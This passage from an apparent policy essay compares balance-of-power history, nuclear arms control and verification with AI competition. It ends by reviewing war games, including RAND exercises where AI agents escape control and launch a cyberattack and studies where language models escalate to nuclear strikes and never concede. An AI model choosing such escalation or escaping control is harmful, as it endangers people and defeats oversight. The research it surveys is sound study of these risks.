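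Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined cases covering more than 2,000 years and found that one state repeatedly achieved dominance. They concluded that the cases are inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and also found strong grounds for doubting that balance is the normal condition. The Stimson Center's remark that multipolar worlds have been by far the most common fits modern Europe better than this longer record.

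Balancing can fail for several reasons besides the temptation to leave the fighting to others. Rulers often cannot tell which of several ambitious neighbours is the real danger. A conqueror can buy off some opponents, bribe officials inside others, and take the rest one at a time. Copying the leading state's reforms would help, but powerful people at home usually resist because they stand to lose from them. A ruler who learns to govern conquered land well can use each conquest to pay for the next.

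States that call in outside help can end up facing a worse danger, as the Greeks and Egyptians did with Rome. Outsiders did more good in modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who thought the European balance survived because powers from the edges, chiefly Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened against whoever was winning at the centre. In a system that already includes every state, there are no outside powers left to intervene.

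The European record is more mixed than older textbooks suggested. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999*, Jack Levy and William Thompson (2005) tested five centuries of alliances and found that the great powers tended to combine against a leading land power, but mainly when its lead was exceptionally large. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they found no such tendency against the leading sea power. Greater concentrations of naval strength went with fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. They explained this difference by arguing that sea powers have wanted markets more than their rivals' territory.

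This distinction makes it hard to predict how others would respond to a lead in technology. A leader that could disarm others would be as threatening as the strongest army in Europe ever was, but it might look much more like a trading power until it used that ability.

These studies concern durability, and Kaufman and colleagues say they do not ask whether balance brings peace or war. Their result may suit Wohlforth, who argued in 1999 that American dominance could last, but the cases came from nine scholars who disagreed about theory. One of them, Daniel Deudney, favours restraint among states over rule by a single state.

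### United China and divided Europe

A count of wars leaves out what people gained or lost between them. The longest comparison available is between China, which has had one government for most of the past two thousand years, and Europe, which has had many since the fall of Rome.

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) uses a model of defence to explain why China tended to be unified while Europe stayed divided. China's gravest threat came from one direction, the steppe to the north. A single government could protect the country by placing its capital and armies near that frontier, as the choice of Beijing illustrates. Europe faced threats from several sides. Armies lose strength with distance, so no single capital could defend every frontier well, and several states survived.

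In their model, a unified government with no strong neighbours in its region needs fewer soldiers and can tax less, so the population grows faster in peacetime. But if invaders break through or the government fails, no other state in the region can limit the damage. China's population grew faster than Europe's in good times but fell much further in bad ones.

Suppose, to use an invented number, that any government has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given century. If one government rules the whole region, the chance that the whole region collapses at once is also 10 percent. If five governments each rule a fifth of it and fail independently, the average loss is still 10 percent of the region, but the chance that all five fail in the same century is one in 100,000.

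The result of the example reverses if one failure is enough to ruin everybody. Five governments with a 10 percent risk each then create a 41 percent chance of general disaster, compared with 10 percent for one government. Dividing power among governments protects people against a bad harvest, a foolish ruler or a lost war, but not against a technology whose accidents cross borders.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the strongest case for division, arguing that Europe grew rich because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. Competition for money and talent kept rulers from suppressing useful innovations everywhere, and an inventor or heretic who fell out with one ruler could move to another's territory. The king of Portugal refused to back Columbus, who later got his ships from Spain. In China, a single court could end the great ocean voyages of the early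 fifteenth century, and there was no rival Chinese state to continue them.

Europeans suffered greatly from this competition. The list behind Motin's European figure contains ten central wars between 1556 and 1945, and it leaves out smaller wars and the wars of conquest that European states fought overseas. Division also did not always produce lasting competition. Both of Motin's Chinese systems ended with one state absorbing the others.

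Scheidel is explaining a single event, the first escape from mass poverty, so we cannot know how often division would produce such an escape. Europe also differed from China in coal, colonies and geography. Even if he is right, his argument is about the speed of innovation. Faster innovation was a great benefit when it produced steam engines and vaccines, but the rivalry that keeps rulers from suppressing inventions may also keep them from delaying a dangerous one until it is safe.

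### How much the record can bear

The record of war spans many centuries but contains far fewer independent cases. A hundred years of European politics with the same five powers is closer to one observation than to a hundred. Studies also reuse the same histories. Motin's article and the book by Kaufman and colleagues both include the collapse of the Greek kingdoms around 200 BC, and much of the evidence about three powers, conquest and unity comes from China.

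How scholars classify a single disputed case can substantially change the evidence. The political scientist Randall Schweller holds that Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States were the only poles from 1936 on. Motin replies that France was still a match for Germany in 1940, so there were at least four. If Schweller is right, the deadliest war in history took place in a system of three great powers rather than many. Haas coded eighteenth-century Hawaii as a system of three, while Motin counts four major powers there. According to *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, some scholars have abandoned the concept of polarity altogether.

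Great wars are also so rare and so uneven in size that long quiet periods can occur by chance. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the underlying risk of war never changes. These models quite often produced a stretch as calm as the one since 1945. He calculated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend. Clauset does not deny that the risk may well have fallen, but the peace has been too short to prove it.

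The Cold War carries more weight in this debate than any other case, but data from those years cannot separate the effect of having only two great powers from the effect of nuclear weapons, because both arrived at almost the same time. Older two-power systems help somewhat. Nearly all of the 1,015 years behind Motin's figure came before 1945, and those systems had a central war about every 35 years. At that rate, two powers would avoid a central war for the 45 years of the Cold War about 28 percent of the time by luck alone. If something more than luck kept the peace, the older systems make it doubtful that having only two powers was enough, and nuclear weapons become the likelier explanation.

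## Nuclear weapons under one power, two powers and many

One state had nuclear weapons for four years, two states held nearly all of them during the Cold War, and nine states have them today. We can use this history to compare war, accidents and domination under three distributions of power, but the comparison is imperfect because the weapons and the states also changed over those eighty years.

### The American monopoly

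The United States was the only nuclear power from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. Many people in America and Britain wanted to use force during that time to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) names the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. James Burnham, who thought that only conquest could create a world state, proposed subverting the Soviet government and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for global peace. One listener remembered a speech in which he argued for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union could retaliate.

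Fearon described the logic of preventive war, in which a state fights because its rival is about to catch up. By that logic, the late 1940s should have been very dangerous, yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union.

One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly is that it probably could not have won quickly. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Its planners did not know where many of their targets were. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. The American public was also tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would betray American principles.

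American complacency also helped keep the peace. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the high-grade uranium and the industry for a bomb. One US war plan assumed that the American monopoly would most probably last until 1956. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet test surprised even those who had roughly predicted its date.

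A government has little reason to fight for its lead if it does not expect to lose it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have triggered a war. If so, better intelligence would have made the American nuclear monopoly more dangerous, which would count against the view that openness calms a technology race.

The monopoly was not much use for coercion short of war either. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, although only the United States had the bomb.

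Peace held during the American monopoly, but the monopoly did not last. It also caused no catastrophic nuclear accident, though four years with a few dozen bombs is a very short trial. The United States did not try to dominate the world, but a few dozen bombs did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. Its restraint owed a good deal to weakness and ignorance, so it is poor evidence of how a state would behave if it could disarm everyone else with little risk or loss to itself.

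### The attempt to give the monopoly away

The United States adopted a plan for international ownership of atomic energy as policy, though it never adopted Einstein's proposal for a world government. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work.

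The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspectors could not control atomic energy if every country ran its own plants, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. It therefore proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel the Authority supplied.

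The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the scheme broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would start the new arms race far ahead of the others. An account by the Los Alamos National Laboratory says that enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation. The consultants did not propose immediate punishment for cheats.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed several important parts. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a rival plan.

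| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | The Authority owns all uranium, mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The Authority runs only dangerous activities, and private firms mine and refine | States keep their own plants |
| **Inspection** | The Authority inspects civilian plants | The same, with a survey of Soviet resources as an early step | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
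| **Punishment** | None that is automatic | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up at the end, with no fixed date | The United States gives them up at the end | Their owner destroys them within three months |

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

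### Why joint control failed

Baruch and the Soviets argued mostly about the veto, which hardly mattered. As Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, without asking the Security Council.

The order of steps mattered much more. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The United States could then have left the talks with its bombs intact and a better idea of what to attack. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because it required the United States to destroy its bombs almost at once with only weak assurance that the Soviet Union was not building any.

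A fairer timetable would have helped, but inspections were also a problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which American planners badly needed to know for their bombing lists. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring system could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

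Neither government much wanted an agreement. Stalin had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials regarded the bomb as a cheap way to counter the large Soviet army, and were not worried about an arms race they expected to win. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

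Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Better-informed officials would probably not have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different conditions, such as two equally strong powers, a Soviet leader who accepted second place, or politicians who worried far more about the distant future.

The study draws lessons for AI and other powerful technologies, some of them encouraging. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had formally offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Scientists wrote much of the plan, and hard-headed officials were willing to support it. But support was shallow, and it faded as relations between the powers worsened and the discovery of Soviet spies alarmed the public.

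The consultants also relied on a technical fix that did not exist. They hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that it could drive a power station but not a bomb. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it has never worked. This is a warning for AI, because the same system may design a medicine or a poison, and a treaty may have to rely on a safeguard that nobody has built yet.

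The 1946 attempt at international control shows how hard it is to move from a monopoly to joint control when each step leaves one side exposed. It is a single case, with one side far ahead and the other under Stalin, so it does not show that rivals can never share control of a dangerous technology.

### Two arsenals that could survive an attack

After 1949 each superpower could hurt the other, but that alone did not make either safe. In the 1950s most of their bombs sat at a limited number of airfields. Whoever struck first might destroy the other's bombers on the ground, so each had a reason to attack quickly in a crisis.

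Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, removes most of the temptation to strike first. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of a country's warheads. A reckless attacker might risk retaliation from a country that started with 20 and has 2 left. But a country that started with 1,000 would still have 100, enough to destroy every large city in most countries, so the attacker would gain almost nothing from attacking. From the 1960s, both superpowers had missiles in hardened silos and in submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could hope to disarm the other.

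There is a limit to how much damage more warheads can do. In the 1960s, analysts at the Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 percent of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise deaths to 39 percent but industrial damage only to 77 percent.

Although the superpowers watched each other as closely as Waltz described, they built far more than this and continued past the point where more weapons became useless. The number of warheads had passed 10,000 by 1959, and NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, puts the peak at about 70,000. Each side aimed at the other's weapons as well as its cities, so every new missile on one side became a new target for the other. Military services also competed for their share of the budget.

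### How close the superpowers came to war

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, while his military chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had nuclear weapons for use against invaders.

The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. At sea, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain could not contact Moscow, thought war might have begun and wanted to ready the torpedo. In these accounts, Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles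 from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

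Many people conclude from these two cases that the world survived partly by luck. Others think they show that the system worked. Kennedy did not retaliate for the lost plane, and both leaders were looking for a way out because each knew how destructive a war would be. Petrov's report was only one stage in a longer process, and Soviet commanders could have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that people generally exaggerate nuclear danger and that Cuba was arguably the last real threat of a thermonuclear war.

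Both views are partly right. Fear of retaliation made Kennedy and Khrushchev cautious, but it could not control the crew of a submarine that had lost contact with its government. Deterrence works on people who have time to think and roughly accurate information, but the worst moments came when officers far from the capital had neither.

The absence of nuclear war from 1949 to 1989 is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk of a nuclear war was 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years was 67 percent. If it was 0.1 percent a year, the chance was 96 percent. Someone who thought these two risks equally likely in 1949 should still have given the higher one a 41 percent chance in 1989.

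There were also accidents that had nothing to do with the enemy. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Even though both rivals were careful, having two nuclear powers meant two sets of such accidents, though none caused a nuclear explosion.

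The Cold War arrangement therefore passed the test of peace between great powers, but nobody can measure how narrowly. It lasted about forty years and ended when one side collapsed, without the war that usually accompanies the fall of a great power. Neither superpower ruled the world, but deterrence protected each one's control over its own bloc. When Soviet tanks entered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, the United States did not risk a nuclear war to stop them.

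### Agreements between enemies

The crisis in Cuba frightened both governments into cooperating. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link, and together with Britain they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from these tests was harming people around the world, and other countries could detect violations from a distance. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left those tests out of the treaty.

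The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union in one respect, because it mostly restricted other countries. Both superpowers wanted to keep Germany, Japan and dozens of other states from building nuclear weapons. In return, they promised to work towards disarmament, but they set no date.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own forces. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and a treaty restricted missile defences to two sites in each country. The limit on defences helped preserve each side's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one side could shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived its first strike, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it, and the other side would have to build more missiles to get through.

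Two conditions that had been missing in 1946 made these limits possible. The arsenals were now similar enough for a roughly equal bargain, and each side could count the other's silos and submarines from space, so neither had to admit inspectors who might report on other things. One would expect both conditions to matter from Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the earlier failure.

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes these talks as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival, but concedes that they did not reduce the arsenals. The launcher freeze did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile, and their totals kept rising. Large cuts came only when the Cold War was ending and the rivalry had eased, though the treaties had made the competition more predictable long before then.

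### A treaty without inspectors

In 1972 the superpowers also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing germs as weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had already given up its own programme, and most governments thought such weapons had little military value.

The Soviet Union used the treaty as cover. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted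 in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

The Soviet government broadly respected the missile limits of 1972 while it was breaking the ban on biological weapons, mostly because the United States could detect missile violations more easily. A missile silo is large and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat who moved to America in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. A ban without inspection can therefore fail even if both sides would rather keep it, because neither can show the other that it has stopped making the weapons.

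### Three large arsenals and no limits

The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits. American officials later judged that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit in 2024 and may have gone slightly over it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

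In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the New START treaty's limits for one more year. The offer did not include verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. President Trump called it a good idea but did not take it up. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in over half a century.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that China's build-up had made agreements between two countries obsolete, as the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned that making Chinese participation a condition risks having no limits at all, because China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* gives these estimates:

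| | Warheads in the military stockpile | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,800 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,800 |
| China | 620 | 34 |

China had about 290 warheads in 2019. Since 2020 it has built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. But growth has recently slowed, to only about 20 warheads in 2025, and China would need to add roughly four or five times as many a year to reach 1,000 by 2030.

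*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) argues from Chinese sources that China has always wanted a reliable ability to strike back at its main adversary, whereas many officials in Washington believe that it wants to equal the United States. In the 1980s that adversary was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could retaliate against Soviet cities. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and feared that American precision weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate.

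An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to a large build-up even if China's aims did not change. Suppose that China has 60 warheads able to reach America. A surprise attack destroys 90 percent of them, and defences stop two-thirds of the rest, so 2 get through. If better American weapons could destroy 95 percent, China would need 120 warheads to get 2 through. If better defences could also stop five-sixths of the survivors, it would need 240. American planners would see a force that had quadrupled as a bid for parity. Zhang therefore expects the size of the build-up to depend heavily on what the United States builds. The United States is now planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

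This reading fits China's past behaviour, but nobody outside its leadership can confirm it, and a force built for retaliation can still be used for coercion. Reassuring three powers at once would also be hard. Two countries can both be content with equal arsenals, but if America wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as America and China combined, no numbers will satisfy both unless China has none. The three could solve this problem by giving up on matching and judging their arsenals only by whether enough weapons would survive an attack. Each side would then need fewer warheads than its rivals combined, but it would have to trust its own estimate of what would survive.

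The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the leaders' statement contained no steps towards limits. It also notes a small change before the meeting, when Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump said that China wanted the United States to cut 2,000 warheads, which would be more than half its stockpile.

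Modest steps look more likely. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that America, Russia and China warn each other before missile tests. America and Russia already do this, as do China and Russia. China also voluntarily warned America before two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A later step could be a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to exceed even if it loaded every launcher. Russia wants Britain and France to join any new agreement, which would bring the number of parties to five.

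By early December 2026 this larger group had not fought a nuclear war, but its members have sometimes fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both countries took care to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The rules are also weakening. In May 2026 a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so.

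On technical safety, the trend is towards faster launch decisions. According to The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one*, China is acquiring satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch its own missiles on such a warning. That would protect its force from a surprise attack, but it would also require Chinese officers to decide quickly whether a warning was real, as Petrov had to. The spread of nuclear weapons has been better for freedom from domination than for safety, since even a weak state with a few bombs is hard to conquer. But those bombs also make the state's rulers harder for outsiders to remove.

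### Where AI differs

Nuclear agreements have worked best where each side could see what the other was doing. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are running a shopping site or training a new weapon. This makes AI harder to monitor than missile silos, and more like the Soviet biological programme. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and harder to restrict without disrupting industry.

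Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and will probably keep doing so regardless of what governments do. A treaty on AI would have to work through governments to bind companies whose customers and investors expect the next product. Baruch faced a small version of this problem when he left uranium mining and refining to private industry.

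AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and its secret police printed 30,000 copies of the official American account of how the bomb worked. The Soviets still needed four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb, because they had to find uranium and build reactors. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a thief who copied them would have the finished product. The thief would still need many advanced chips to run the model widely or to build its successor, so chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. A lead in AI could therefore be shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, unless the leader improved its models faster than others could steal them.

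The danger of AI is also less obvious than the danger of nuclear weapons was in 1946, when people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe add that accidents with AI are likely to be harder to prevent because AI, unlike a bomb, can adapt to its surroundings.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI concerns the second strike. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little, and a rival with twice as many is not much more dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A state that falls behind cannot rely on a protected reserve of older AI to deter a far more capable system. If the leader's AI could find submarines or stop missiles, it might even remove other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under the proposal known as MAIM, rivals would threaten sabotage before the leader's AI became that capable,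 instead of retaliation afterwards. A government would then have to act on a guess about its rival's future capabilities, and no Cold War crisis shows how leaders make such guesses.

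## War games, simulated crises and opinion surveys

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to build a superintelligence. Researchers have therefore asked people to act out such decisions, and have recently run similar exercises with language models. Others have surveyed citizens about how much power they would give a world body. All these studies deal with hypothetical situations, and the results of a game depend partly on the rules its designers wrote.

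### People playing an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In each game, four teams played the governments of the United States and China and two technology firms, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covered about two years. The teams chose research projects and up to two policy actions without seeing one another's choices, and they could keep some actions secret. If a team built the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually decided whether that AI was safe.

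The two governments normally raced each other. In most games they competed through companies that they funded or bought services from, and in a large minority they competed directly. The firms usually sided with their own country. Only a few games led to agreements to slow down or to build the AI jointly. When the facilitator then asked each party in private whether it was complying, usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity was cheating.

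No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Some players paused at an earlier stage, and their games often ended better.

The games also included preventive attacks, which the formal race models leave out. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and a few ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome usually required an agreement that each side's system of government would survive, whoever won. But they could not say what would make the winner keep that promise, a problem Fearon identified in bargains between rising and declining states.

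The facilitators thought that building up armies was less destabilising than building up cyberattack capabilities, perhaps because armies are harder to build up in secret. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the second could steal the first's research and erase its lead in a single turn. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to take over Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

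The 43 games are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count the races or agreements, and use only words such as "most" and "few". They rely on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the study, and who had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games. The facilitators designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind.

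The way a game ends also affects its results. A team that breaks a treaty in the closing minutes never has to negotiate with its victims again, whereas a real government expects to keep dealing with its rivals. The extra danger from a second AI project also came from a rule about the ending. If two teams deployed their AI, each rolled for safety separately, and one failure was enough to spoil the ending. Suppose each project had an 80 percent chance of being safe. Two projects would then both be safe only 64 percent of the time.

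The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and most players came from Europe and North America. They tended to portray China as careful about AI safety and more consistent than the United States. Their portrayal reflects how such people imagine the Chinese government, not how it would behave. Many of these players already worried about AI risk, but they cut corners when they played a company in a race. This makes it harder to believe that informing people about the danger would be enough to slow them down.

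RAND has run many shorter exercises in which players act as a committee of senior American officials and must recommend a response to an AI crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with each run lasting about two hours. A second *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues 2025) describes four runs in which AI agents that had escaped control carried out a global cyberattack. A third (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus caused a pandemic.

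These exercises can show whether officials have the plans and legal authority they need in an emergency. They are much less informative about competition between powers, because everyone plays for the same government, with no one playing its rival. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports exercises with the same limitation, in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers facing criminals who misused an AI model.

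### Language models playing states

Researchers can run far more war games with language models than with busy officials, and they can record every move. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each game, copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries, which dealt with one another for fourteen simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran every model ten times in each of three scenarios: one that began after an invasion, one after a cyberattack, and a neutral one.

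Each action received a severity score, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the ordinary models. Its average daily score per country rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario, in which no country had attacked another. Military strength grew under every model in every scenario, and no model showed a statistically significant de-escalation.

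Nuclear strikes were much rarer, and their frequency depended heavily on the model. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. About one in 500 of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario was a nuclear strike. For GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that hasn't been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, the rate was about one in fourteen. One of its explanations ended, "We have it! Let's use it." All the models faced the same eight-country world, so the difference must lie mainly in the models.

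Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side whose action had changed.

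In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for use against military forces. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though they sometimes reduced the violence.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
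| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic attack or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages in the table are shares of each model's appearances, and a game that a model plays against itself counts as two appearances. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action.

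GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. On a scale that ends at 1,000, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

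Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons does not restrain these models, and that nuclear threats rarely deterred them. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and shows of force, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The game's rules explain some of this, because they made refusing to concede a good strategy. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that held back while its rival attacked would therefore lose territory automatically. The models could infer this from the results of earlier turns.

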